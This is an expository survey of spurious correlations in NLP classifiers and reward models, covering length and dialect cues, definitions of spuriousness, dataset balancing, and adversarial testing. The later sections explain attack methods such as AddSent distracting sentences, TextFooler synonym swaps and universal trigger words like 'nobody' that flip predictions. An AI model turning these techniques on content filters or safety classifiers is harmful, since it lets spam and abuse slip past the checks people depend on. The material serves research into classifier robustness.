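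Even the length of a text can be a cue. In Ax-to-Grind, a dataset of news in Urdu, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real ones are often brief agency reports. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, examined this dataset and five others with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, using three checks:

1. **Held-out score.** Train on 80 percent of a dataset and test on the rest. This is the usual in-distribution test, which a length cue passes.
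2. **Transfer.** Test the trained classifier on a second dataset for the same task. If length goes with the label only in the first dataset, a classifier that relies on it should do badly on the second.
3. **Length control.** Cut every article to at most 50 words, then train and test again. If the score collapses, the classifier probably needed the difference in length or something in the deleted text.

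These are the results of the first two checks:

| Task | Training dataset | Held-out accuracy (%) | Second dataset | Transfer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news, Urdu | Ax-to-Grind | 92.9 | Notri-Fact | 50.1 |
| Fake news, Urdu | Notri-Fact | 95.3 | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3 |
| Fake news, English | WELFake | 98.8 | ISOT | 50.0 |
| Fake news, English | ISOT | 100.0 | WELFake | 50.1 |
| Sarcasm, English | Sarcasm Corpus V2 | 78.7 | TweetEval | 64.0 |

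The classifier trained on Ax-to-Grind called 99.7 percent of the Notri-Fact articles fake, although only half were. In Notri-Fact, both fake and real articles average 160 to 170 words, so a rule that long articles are fake would produce this result. Haroon also reports a macro F1 score of 0.005 for this test, which can't be right. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two classes, and calling nearly everything fake in a balanced dataset would give about 0.34. The reported value fits the F1 score for real articles alone.

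The third check gives little support to length as an explanation, though it remains plausible. Cutting the Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words reduced accuracy only from 92.9 to 92.2 percent, so the classifier did not need the large differences in length to do well. The cut did not remove the cue completely, however, because many real articles were shorter than 50 words. Haroon reports no transfer result for the classifier trained on shortened articles. A more direct test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles and see whether the original classifier then labeled them real.

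The two Urdu datasets also differ in topic. Politics dominates the vocabulary of Ax-to-Grind, while cricket and film are prominent in Notri-Fact. A classifier that had learned to recognise fake political stories could fail on sports news even if it did not use length. Labelling standards can also differ between datasets, for instance if one counts satire as fake and the other leaves it out. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare articles on the same topic and have people relabel a sample of the second dataset by the first one's rules.

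For the English datasets, length is an unlikely explanation. The classifier read only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article, and the average article had 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT. Most articles probably filled the limit, so the classifier had no information about their full length. Haroon's other suggestion is more convincing. All the real articles in ISOT come from the news agency Reuters, so a classifier can learn to recognise Reuters instead of accurate reporting. Even a simple word-based classifier scored 100 percent on ISOT.

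Most of the sarcasm classifier's drop from 78.7 to 64.0 percent reflects a harder dataset, since a classifier trained on TweetEval itself reached only 68.5 percent on held-out tweets. The result for the opposite direction is unusable because the paper says in one place that the classifier repeatedly collapsed to a single answer and in another that a technical error prevented the test.

### Classifiers that score language models' answers

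Developers score answers with reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers, or prompt a language model to judge which of two answers is better. If people often preferred longer answers because they were more complete, a reward model trained on those choices can learn to favour length itself. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by Singhal and colleagues on length as a spurious correlation in this kind of training.

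One way to control for length is to split the test pairs by whether people preferred the longer answer. Suppose they preferred it in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and a reward model agrees with them on 540 of those 600 but on only 200 of the other 400. Its overall accuracy is 74 percent, but it is 90 percent when people preferred the longer answer and 50 percent when they preferred the shorter one. This gap suggests that the model scores answers higher for being longer, though the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer could also be harder to judge.

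Another way is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Let p be the probability that a judge prefers system A's answer to system B's, and d the number of extra words in A's answer, in hundreds. The analyst fits

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b · d

to many comparisons, and uses a alone to calculate how often A would win if the answers were equally long. With invented values of a = 0.4 and b = 0.45, A wins 70 percent of the time when its answers are 100 words longer, but 60 percent at equal length. The same method works for formatting, with the number of headings or bullet points in place of words. Its weakness is that extra words may contain useful information. The adjustment then takes away credit that A deserved.

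Position is easier to control because the order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality. The tester shows the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer is shown first both times, its choice depended on position. Averaging over the two orders cancels any advantage this gives to either system.

Dialect can affect these scores, as it does in toxicity detection. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. When a program rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE, the models' accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the original answers higher on average than the rewritten ones.

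However, the rewriting may have made the text worse. In an earlier study, students who spoke AAE had rated the output of one of the two rewriting methods 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only 6 of the 17 models gave higher average scores to mainstream English. Those texts were mostly tweets, which the models scored without a prompt, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dialect either.

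## Which correlations are spurious

Most people would call it a mistake for a toxicity classifier to flag a comment because it contains the word "gay", but not because it contains "idiot", although both words correlate with the label "toxic" in the training data. Researchers disagree about what separates the two cases, and what a test should require depends on the answer. If a word has no bearing on the label, changing it should not change the prediction. If the word matters in combination with other words, a test that requires the prediction to stay the same would count correct predictions as errors.

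*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers and found four common reasons for calling a correlation spurious. Some of the papers gave more than one reason.

- It does not hold beyond the training data (44 percent of papers).
- It is irrelevant to the task (36 percent).
- Relying on it does harm, for instance to a minority group (28 percent).
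- A person doing the task would not use it (18 percent).

Only 4 percent used the definition from statistics, which counts a correlation as spurious if it is not causal. Under this definition, a spurious correlation can still be stable and useful for prediction. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness helps predict the tides without affecting them. The most popular reason is also incomplete, because one can always imagine data in which a given correlation fails, and researchers rarely say which data they have in mind.

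### The case against every single-word correlation

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in tasks that require language understanding, no single word should give any information about the label. If there are two labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 among the texts that contain any given word. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems.

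Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing", which occurs mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that it can also follow "not" or appear in a sarcastic remark, and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, but they object to using it in a test of whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

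They use a simple model to explain why real datasets violate the condition. Imagine a writer who draws texts from an ideal collection, in which half of the texts containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever the writer draws a negative text with "amazing" in it, they reject it with probability r and draw again. All of the positive texts with the word survive, but only a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones do. The share of positive texts among the survivors is therefore

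(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

This is 0.5 if r is 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues claim that the outcome resembles the effect of many human biases, not that writers work this way.

Collecting more data from the same writers does not help. If n texts contain the word, the observed share p̂ has an expected value of 1/(2 − r) and a variance of (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). A larger n reduces the variance but leaves the expected value where it was, so the skew becomes easier to detect. The test statistic is

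z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share one would expect without bias, here 0.5. If r is 0.2, the expected share is 0.556. With that share, z is about 1.1 for a word that occurs in 100 texts, 3.5 for one that occurs in 1,000 and 11.1 for one that occurs in 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because there are three labels. They set a strict threshold, a z of about 5, because they tested about 28,000 words at once. Many more words exceeded it than earlier rankings of artifacts in SNLI would suggest. Those rankings favoured words with an extreme skew, such as "nobody", whereas the z-test also picks out very common words with a slight skew. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

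A large z is evidence that a skew exists, but the skew may be small or harmless. With r = 0.01, the share would be only 0.5025, yet z would reach 5 after about a million occurrences. Gardner and colleagues therefore also checked whether classifiers respond to such words. They gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model (a relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The high-z words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

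These figures are weak evidence of how the classifiers treat the same words in a full sentence, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier given only "nobody" must still output a label, and the one that usually goes with that word is a reasonable guess.

Gardner and colleagues' own data also contain an exception to the rule. They ran their test on the task of deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun. The combination of "have" and "of" was a very strong predictor of the answer, but they do not count it as an artifact, because a phrase with "of" almost never belongs to "have". A simple feature can therefore be a legitimate predictor, but recognising one requires knowledge of grammar, because the z-statistic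 cannot distinguish it from an artifact.

### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word's correlation with the label differs from its effect on the label. He demonstrates this with a toy grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was delicious", in which the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment and the subject does not affect it.

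The grammar produces positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the two opposite combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If α is 0.6, 80 percent of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label well, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the label.

The verb and the adjective can behave in the opposite way. The table gives invented counts for two sets of 200 sentences that the grammar could produce.

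| Ending | Label | Balanced set | More natural set |
|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive | 50 | 90 |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive | 50 | 10 |
| was disappointing | Negative | 50 | 80 |
| wasn't delicious | Negative | 50 | 20 |

In the balanced set, each of the four words occurs equally often with both labels, as Gardner and colleagues require. Yet changing "delicious" to "disappointing", or "was" to "wasn't", always reverses the label. In the more natural set, 82 percent of the sentences with "delicious" are positive and 67 percent of those with "wasn't" are negative. These correlations arise because people use negation less than half the time, and more often in one kind of sentence than in the other, so they can occur without any annotator bias.

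To remove every correlation between a single word and the label, exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones would have to contain a negation. A larger grammar would add more such conditions, and Eisenstein expects real data almost never to meet them. He recommends concentrating on words that correlate with the label even though changing the word would not change the label. Recognizing that "pizza" is such a word and "delicious" is not requires some knowledge of the task.

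He worries more about "pizza" because habits vary more than meanings do. The next group of reviewers may well prefer sushi, but they are unlikely to use "delicious" as a criticism. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. "Boring" may be a stronger sign of a bad review for books than for kitchen appliances, but they don't call the correlation spurious, because the word directly affects the label.

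In real language, unlike in the toy grammar, the subject of a sentence sometimes affects its sentiment. "The beer was cold" is praise, but "The pizza was cold" is a complaint. Whether a word can be changed without changing the sentiment therefore depends on the rest of the sentence.

### Counterfactual invariance

An invariance is the requirement that an answer stay the same under a label-preserving edit. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this idea a precise form. Let Z be a property that should not matter, such as the director of a film. Let X(z) be the review as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

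f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′.

The difficulty is that only one version of each review exists. Swapping names approximates another version fairly well, but many properties are harder to change. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning an American text into a British one. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but it is debatable whether "Congress" should become "Parliament".

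Veitch and colleagues therefore derived statistical checks that need only a record of Z for each example, not edited texts. The right check depends on how the text and the label came about.

- If the label came first and the writer expressed it in the text, as with a star rating, the predictions must be independent of Z among texts with the same correct label. This can be called the same-label check.
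- If readers chose the label after reading the text, as with votes on whether a review is helpful, and a hidden common cause links the label to Z, the predictions must be independent of Z over all texts together. This can be called the overall check.

Suppose 80 percent of the reviews of one director's films are positive, against 50 percent of all other reviews. A classifier that gets every review right will label 80 percent of the first group positive and 50 percent of the second. It passes the same-label check, because it treats all positive reviews alike, but fails the overall check. Training it to pass the overall check would make it misclassify some reviews.

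Veitch and colleagues tested this by planting a cue in Amazon reviews of clothing. They altered common words, for example by writing "thexxxxx" for "the", so that the altered form correlated with the rating. They then penalised BERT during training for failing one check or the other. Changing the planted cue altered 1.4 percent of the predictions when the penalty was for failing the same-label check, which is the right one for ratings. The other penalty achieved 2.8 percent at best, and made the classifier much less accurate when it was strong. With natural cues, the wrong penalty could make a classifier more sensitive to the property it was supposed to ignore.

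Passing a check does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. A director's name could raise some reviews' scores and lower others, and the effects could cancel out in the statistics. Invariance can also be too strict a requirement. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A helpfulness classifier that must ignore sentiment completely cannot use this extra detail, even if it is useful in every setting.

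In another experiment, Veitch and colleagues let Z stand for the presence of negation words in MNLI. Penalizing failures of the same-label check greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, and overall accuracy fell only slightly. The penalty discouraged the classifier from treating pairs with the same label differently, which is compatible with using "not" correctly. A classifier that gets every pair right passes the same-label check for any property, including negation, so the result does not show that an NLI classifier should ignore "not".

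### A director's name and the word "not"

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers have used "spurious" for two different problems. A sentiment classifier should ignore the name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". But a classifier needs the word "not" to recognise that the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time".

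They describe the difference with two probabilities.

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes if one takes an example with the feature and the label, and replaces the feature with something else that fits.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the label appears if one takes an example with neither the feature nor the label, and adds the feature.

Suppose replacing "not" changes the label of 70 of 100 contradictions that contain it, and inserting "not" into 100 other pairs turns 20 of them into contradictions. The probability of necessity is then 0.7 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.2. For a director's name in a film review, both probabilities are close to zero.

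Both probabilities are averages over many contexts, so individual examples can differ from them. The premise "The woman was happy" contradicts the hypothesis "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" with or without the "not". Conversely, the title "Titanic" matters in a review that says a film was "on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost anything in language, a view close to that of Gardner and colleagues. They add the probability of necessity, which indicates how to test for reliance on a cue.

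| | Director's name in a film review | "Not" in an NLI hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | Near zero | High |
| Probability of sufficiency | Near zero | Low |
| What the tester changes | The name | The rest of the pair, keeping "not" |
| What the classifier should do | Give the same answer | Follow the change in the correct label |

An invariance test is enough for the name. To test for reliance on "not", we can keep the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" and change the premise to "The differential will stay the same". The correct label becomes entailment, but a classifier that relies on "not" alone will still answer "contradiction". Removing "not" would not expose this fault, because the classifier would change its answer, as would one that handles negation correctly. Removing the word is still useful for detecting a classifier that ignores negation. Feder and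 colleagues use the term "sensitivity tests" for tests in which a minimal edit changes the correct label.

Changing the rest of the example may make it difficult for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues show this for word overlap, which they also class as having a high probability of necessity. They compared accuracy on HANS with accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs whose premise contains more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words.

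| Classifier | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, non-entailed (%) | MNLI, entailed (%) | MNLI, non-entailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

BERT appears to rely almost entirely on overlap when tested on HANS, but only modestly when tested on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar constructions in HANS account for part of the gap. The MNLI figures could understate the reliance, because a classifier can get some of the non-entailed pairs right by using negation in the premise as a second cue. The true reliance probably lies between the two results.

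### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset cannot remove every spurious correlation between cues and labels without also removing useful knowledge. Balancing means adding, removing or reweighting examples until a cue appears equally often with every label.

"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" uses an example training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition that no single word predicts the label. A classifier could still get all four right by memorising pairs of words. It would then misread "not very good" as positive, because that phrase contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing the pairs too, for instance by adding "very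 good" with a negative label, but then the data would contain nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if one balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text.

The first half of this argument is a problem for Gardner and colleagues, who concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. The second half is less damaging because they never ask anyone to balance whole phrases, and labelling "very good" as negative would be wrong. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful middle ground between too little balancing and too much.

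In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried single-word balancing on thousands of words, weighting each training example so that every word would be about equally associated with each label. The datasets included SNLI, QQP (paraphrase detection) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). The table shows the average gap between a label's share of the examples containing a given word, or a given pair of adjacent words, and its share of the whole dataset.

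| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The single words became more balanced, but the word pairs became less balanced, much as Schwartz and Stanovsky's example would suggest. On MNLI, which already had little single-word skew, the method made even the single words less balanced (0.022 before and 0.084 after).

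Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reweighted data. For the words with the strongest skew, they compared the model's accuracy on test examples that had the word's usual label with its accuracy on the others. For SNLI and QQP, the model was still more accurate on examples with the usual label, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 80,000 tries. For QNLI, there was no longer a clear sign of a difference.

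This is good evidence that reweighting is not enough, but weaker evidence that balancing in general must fail. Reweighting reduced the average skew in SNLI by only 30 percent, so some remaining bias is to be expected. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder. The word "favorite" occurs mostly in neutral hypotheses, for example, because a photograph's caption rarely reveals what someone likes best. Serrano and colleagues suspect that some of the exceptions are low quality. Giving more weight to a few unusual examples also doesn't add the variety that new examples would.

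Balancing works better for cues that are irrelevant to the label. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to the end of some MNLI hypotheses and trained RoBERTa either only on pairs with the marker or only on pairs without it, with all labels equally common. Either version did about equally well on both kinds of pair. When they did the same with high and low word overlap, a classifier trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailment. Its training data had no correlation between overlap and the label, so learning such a correlation could not have caused the failure. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of pair require different skills, such as recognising synonyms for one and knowing facts about the world for the other. The "!!" marker is also a much simpler feature than word overlap, which may explain part of the difference.

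Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that some correlations are worth learning. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy when they receive a gift. This assumption is sometimes false, but a reader who has no other information does better with it. A classifier could not learn it from a dataset in which gifts appeared equally often with happiness and unhappiness. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, such as assumptions about which gender goes with which profession, because acting on these does harm even when nothing else is known.

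They recommend adding more negation, sarcasm and metaphor to training data instead of balancing it further, and letting classifiers decline to answer. One of their examples is the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classified it as positive with 99.99 percent confidence, and three methods of analysis each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words.

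Schwartz and Stanovsky disagree with Gardner and colleagues less than it seems, because test sets and training sets serve different purposes. A test set needs many examples of "not amazing" and sarcastic uses of "amazing" to show whether a classifier understands them, even if they are rare in real reviews. A training set with the same proportions would hide that most people who write "amazing" liked the film. Gardner and colleagues say that balanced data are necessary for evaluation, but only "presumably" for training. Schwartz and Stanovsky direct most of their criticism at training sets, and accept that removing some correlations from them can improve generalisation.

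The claim that no single word should predict the label is therefore a reasonable rule for building tests of language understanding, apart from cases such as "have" and "of", but a poor one for deciding what a classifier may use. A developer has good reason to stop a sentiment classifier from using directors' names, but for "not" the better remedy is to add examples in which it appears with other labels. A score on a balanced test also needs careful interpretation, because it can be well below the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews, where "amazing" nearly always expresses praise.

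## Adversarial testing

An ordinary test score is an average over texts that weren't chosen to fool the classifier. Spammers, however, can keep rewording a message until it gets through. Supporters of adversarial testing therefore hold that a classifier is only as reliable as its worst answer on the inputs it may meet. In *Dynabench*, a paper about a website where people try to fool language models, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) call the average case "much less interesting" than the worst case for systems that are to deal with people in critical settings.

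Adversarial testing is useful even when no one is attacking the model, because a spurious cue gives the right answer on most ordinary examples. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, therefore consider ordinary tests too lenient on systems that rely on such cues. An adversarial tester looks for examples where the cue gives the wrong answer and, unlike someone writing a challenge set, can use the model's own answers to decide what to try next.

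### Accuracy under the worst edit

The tester first decides which edits to permit. Let A(x) contain a text x and all permitted edits of it, each with the same correct label y. The accuracy of a classifier f under the worst edit is the share of the n test examples on which it is right for every member of A(x):

(1/n) · Σ min 1[f(x′) = y],

where the minimum runs over all x′ in A(x), and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

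Accuracy under the worst permitted edit is usually infeasible to compute. If each word of a 20-word sentence has ten permitted synonyms, the sentence has 11^20 versions, or about 7 × 10^20, and a search tries only a few hundred of them. A better search might find errors that this one missed, so accuracy after the search is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst edit.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the search finds an edit that makes the classifier wrong. If a classifier is 90 percent accurate and the search succeeds on 80 percent of the inputs it got right, accuracy after the attack is 90 × 0.2 = 18 percent. Both figures depend on the permitted edits and the classifier, so a high success rate can simply mean that the tester permitted too much.

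### A distracting sentence

Jia and Liang tested reading comprehension systems trained on SQuAD by adding one sentence to the end of the passage and leaving the question unchanged. To the passage about John Elway's Super Bowl at age 38, they added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A system that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

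Their main method, AddSent, produces these sentences in five steps:

1. A program changes the question's meaning by replacing names, numbers, nouns and adjectives. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
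4. Five crowd workers correct the sentence separately, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.
5. The program tries each remaining version on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 75.4 to 36.4 percent. Jia and Liang also ran a version that skipped the last step and instead added one of the approved sentences at random.

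| | Original passage | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems, average F1 (%) | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Crowd workers, F1 (%) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Choosing the worst sentence instead of a random one lowered scores by about 10 points for both people and the systems. People sometimes make mistakes, and taking the worst of up to five attempts picks out those mistakes. The random sentence gives a fairer comparison. It lowered the systems' scores by 29 points and people's by 3, so most of the systems' drop did not depend on searching for the worst sentence.

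A more aggressive method, AddAny, adds ten words to the passage that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and repeatedly swaps in others, including words from the question, to lower the system's expected score. The average score of four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7 percent. But AddAny needs thousands of queries per question, and it produces gibberish that is unlikely to appear in a real passage.

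### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang distinguish two faults. An oversensitive model changes its answer after an edit that doesn't change the meaning, as image classifiers do when someone adds noise too faint to see. An overstable model fails to react to a difference in meaning. Asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880, it may take its answer from the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", because most of the words match the question.

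Jia and Liang attribute the model's error on the Tadakatsu example to overstability, because the model misses the difference between the added sentence and the question. The error can look like oversensitivity because the added sentence changes the model's answer but leaves the correct answer unchanged. BERT was also overstable on HANS, where it answered "entailment" even after the subject and object were swapped. The sentiment classifier that reacted to "Spielberg" would be oversensitive.

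Their analysis of the errors supports this diagnosis. When the added sentence made a correct answer wrong, the system took its new answer from that sentence 96.6 percent of the time, compared with only 27.3 percent for people. The systems also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves fewer words shared with the added sentence.

Retraining helped less than it first seemed to. Jia and Liang trained one system, BiDAF, on passages with uncorrected AddSent sentences, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4 percent. When they moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2 percent, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and familiar fake answers, which are also spurious cues.

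Newer systems do much better. The best fine-tuned model that Gupta and colleagues tested on AddSent in 2023 had an F1 score of 84.1 percent, 9.7 points below its score on ordinary SQuAD. But they used AddSent as a fixed test set, and searching for new adversarial sentences against this model might have lowered its score further.

### Replacing words until the answer changes

Most automatic attacks on text classifiers change the text itself. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced one of the best-known, TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. It needs to see only the classifier's probabilities, not its weights. Like other attacks of this kind, it has four parts:

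- The goal is any wrong label.
- The permitted edits replace a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.
- The constraints require the new word to be the same part of speech, and a separate program must rate the old and new texts as sufficiently similar in meaning.
- The search begins by deleting each word in turn to see how much the probability of the correct label falls. It then goes through the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones such as "the". If a replacement produces a wrong label, the search stops, choosing the most similar text if several work. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

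Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test examples per dataset. These are the results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the two accuracies.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 86.0 | 11.5 | 87 | 16.7 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 90.9 | 13.6 | 85 | 6.1 |
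| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0 | 6.6 | 93 | 13.9 |
| News topics (AG) | 94.2 | 12.5 | 87 | 22.0 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 80 | 11.7 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 96 | 18.5 |
| MNLI | 85.1 | 9.6 | 89 | 15.2 |

The SNLI texts average eight words, so TextFooler typically changed one or two. In one example, the premise mentions a child with a beach ball, and the hypothesis "The child is at the beach" becomes "The youngster is at the shore". The premise neither confirms nor rules out either version, but BERT's answer changed. Ranking the words made the attack much stronger. When the search replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell only to 59.2 percent.

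These results are weak evidence about spurious cues. TextFooler finds words that influence the prediction, and words like "delightful" and "dull" should influence a sentiment classifier. BERT may also have failed on "youngster" because the word is rarer than "child", rather than because "child" was a cue.

If BERT's errors came mainly from cues in the training data, other classifiers trained on the same data should make the same errors. On IMDB, two older networks mostly avoided them, correctly classifying 84 and 85 percent of the TextFooler texts that BERT had misclassified. On SNLI, where annotation artifacts are common, two other networks classified only 58 and 55 percent correctly. Shared cues could explain the lower SNLI results, but the same would happen if TextFooler's edits had changed the correct label more often on SNLI than on IMDB.

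### One word for every input

A universal trigger is a word or short string that causes errors on almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers with the help of the classifier's weights. Let e be the vector of the current trigger word, e′ that of a possible replacement, and L the average loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants. The search looks for the word that minimises

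(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where the gradient ∇L describes how L responds to small changes in e. The product estimates how much the swap would change the loss. The search starts with "the" and repeats this step over many batches of examples.

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. They searched with two classifiers and then tried the words on a third, which gave these results:

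| Correct label | Added word | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Entailment | championship | 90.9 | 0.8 |
| Neutral | nobody | 83.0 | 13.6 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 85.2 | 60.7 |

The trigger words closely matched the annotation artifacts in SNLI. "Nobody", for example, is the hypothesis word most strongly associated with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues also found effective attack words without a search, by choosing words strongly associated with contradiction in the dataset. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to entailed hypotheses lowered one classifier's accuracy to between 1.5 and 3.8 percent.

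This is much better evidence of reliance on spurious cues than TextFooler provides, although the accuracy figures are open to question because the added word can change the correct label. A hypothesis that begins with "nobody" may no longer follow from the premise, or may not make sense, and "championship" adds something the premise doesn't mention. But adding "tv" does not turn an entailment into a contradiction. With "nobody", one classifier changed its answer to "contradiction" on 99.4 percent of the entailed pairs, so the premise can have had little influence on its answers.

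Predictions on contradictions were harder to change. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers treat shared words as a sign of entailment, the cue that HANS tests for. A fixed trigger can't exploit this cue because its words stay the same for every example and can't be matched to each premise.

In SQuAD, the triggers depended less on word statistics. The researchers put a string containing a fixed answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions, in front of every passage, and the attacked system gave that answer 46.7 percent of the time. Strings built from words that often appear near real answers were much less effective. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where". The system evidently chose a phrase of the type that matched the question word and made little use of the rest of the question,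 which is another example of overstability.

For sentiment, the search could not use words that express an opinion. It found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. Fiennes is an actors' surname, so part of the effect may resemble the Spielberg example, but Wallace and colleagues did not trace this trigger to the training data. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) argues that simple checks can easily detect such irregular strings, and instead tries to generate natural-sounding ones for sentiment classifiers.

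### People as the search procedure

People can also find adversarial examples, and they can write entirely new ones. *Adversarial NLI* introduced ANLI, a dataset that crowd workers wrote in three rounds. Each worker received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's probabilities immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the others. Two other people then labelled each pair that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again.

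| Round | Model to fool | Apparent errors (%) | Errors others confirmed (%) | Median tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7 | 18.3 | 2 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 16.6 | 8.1 | 4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, retrained | 17.5 | 8.6 | 4 |

The third round also used new kinds of passage, such as news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages, the confirmed error rate fell further, to 6.9 percent. Checkers rejected about half of the apparent errors in the last two rounds, so even people trying to write a valid example often produce one whose label others don't accept.

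Each test set consists only of confirmed errors, with the three labels equally common.

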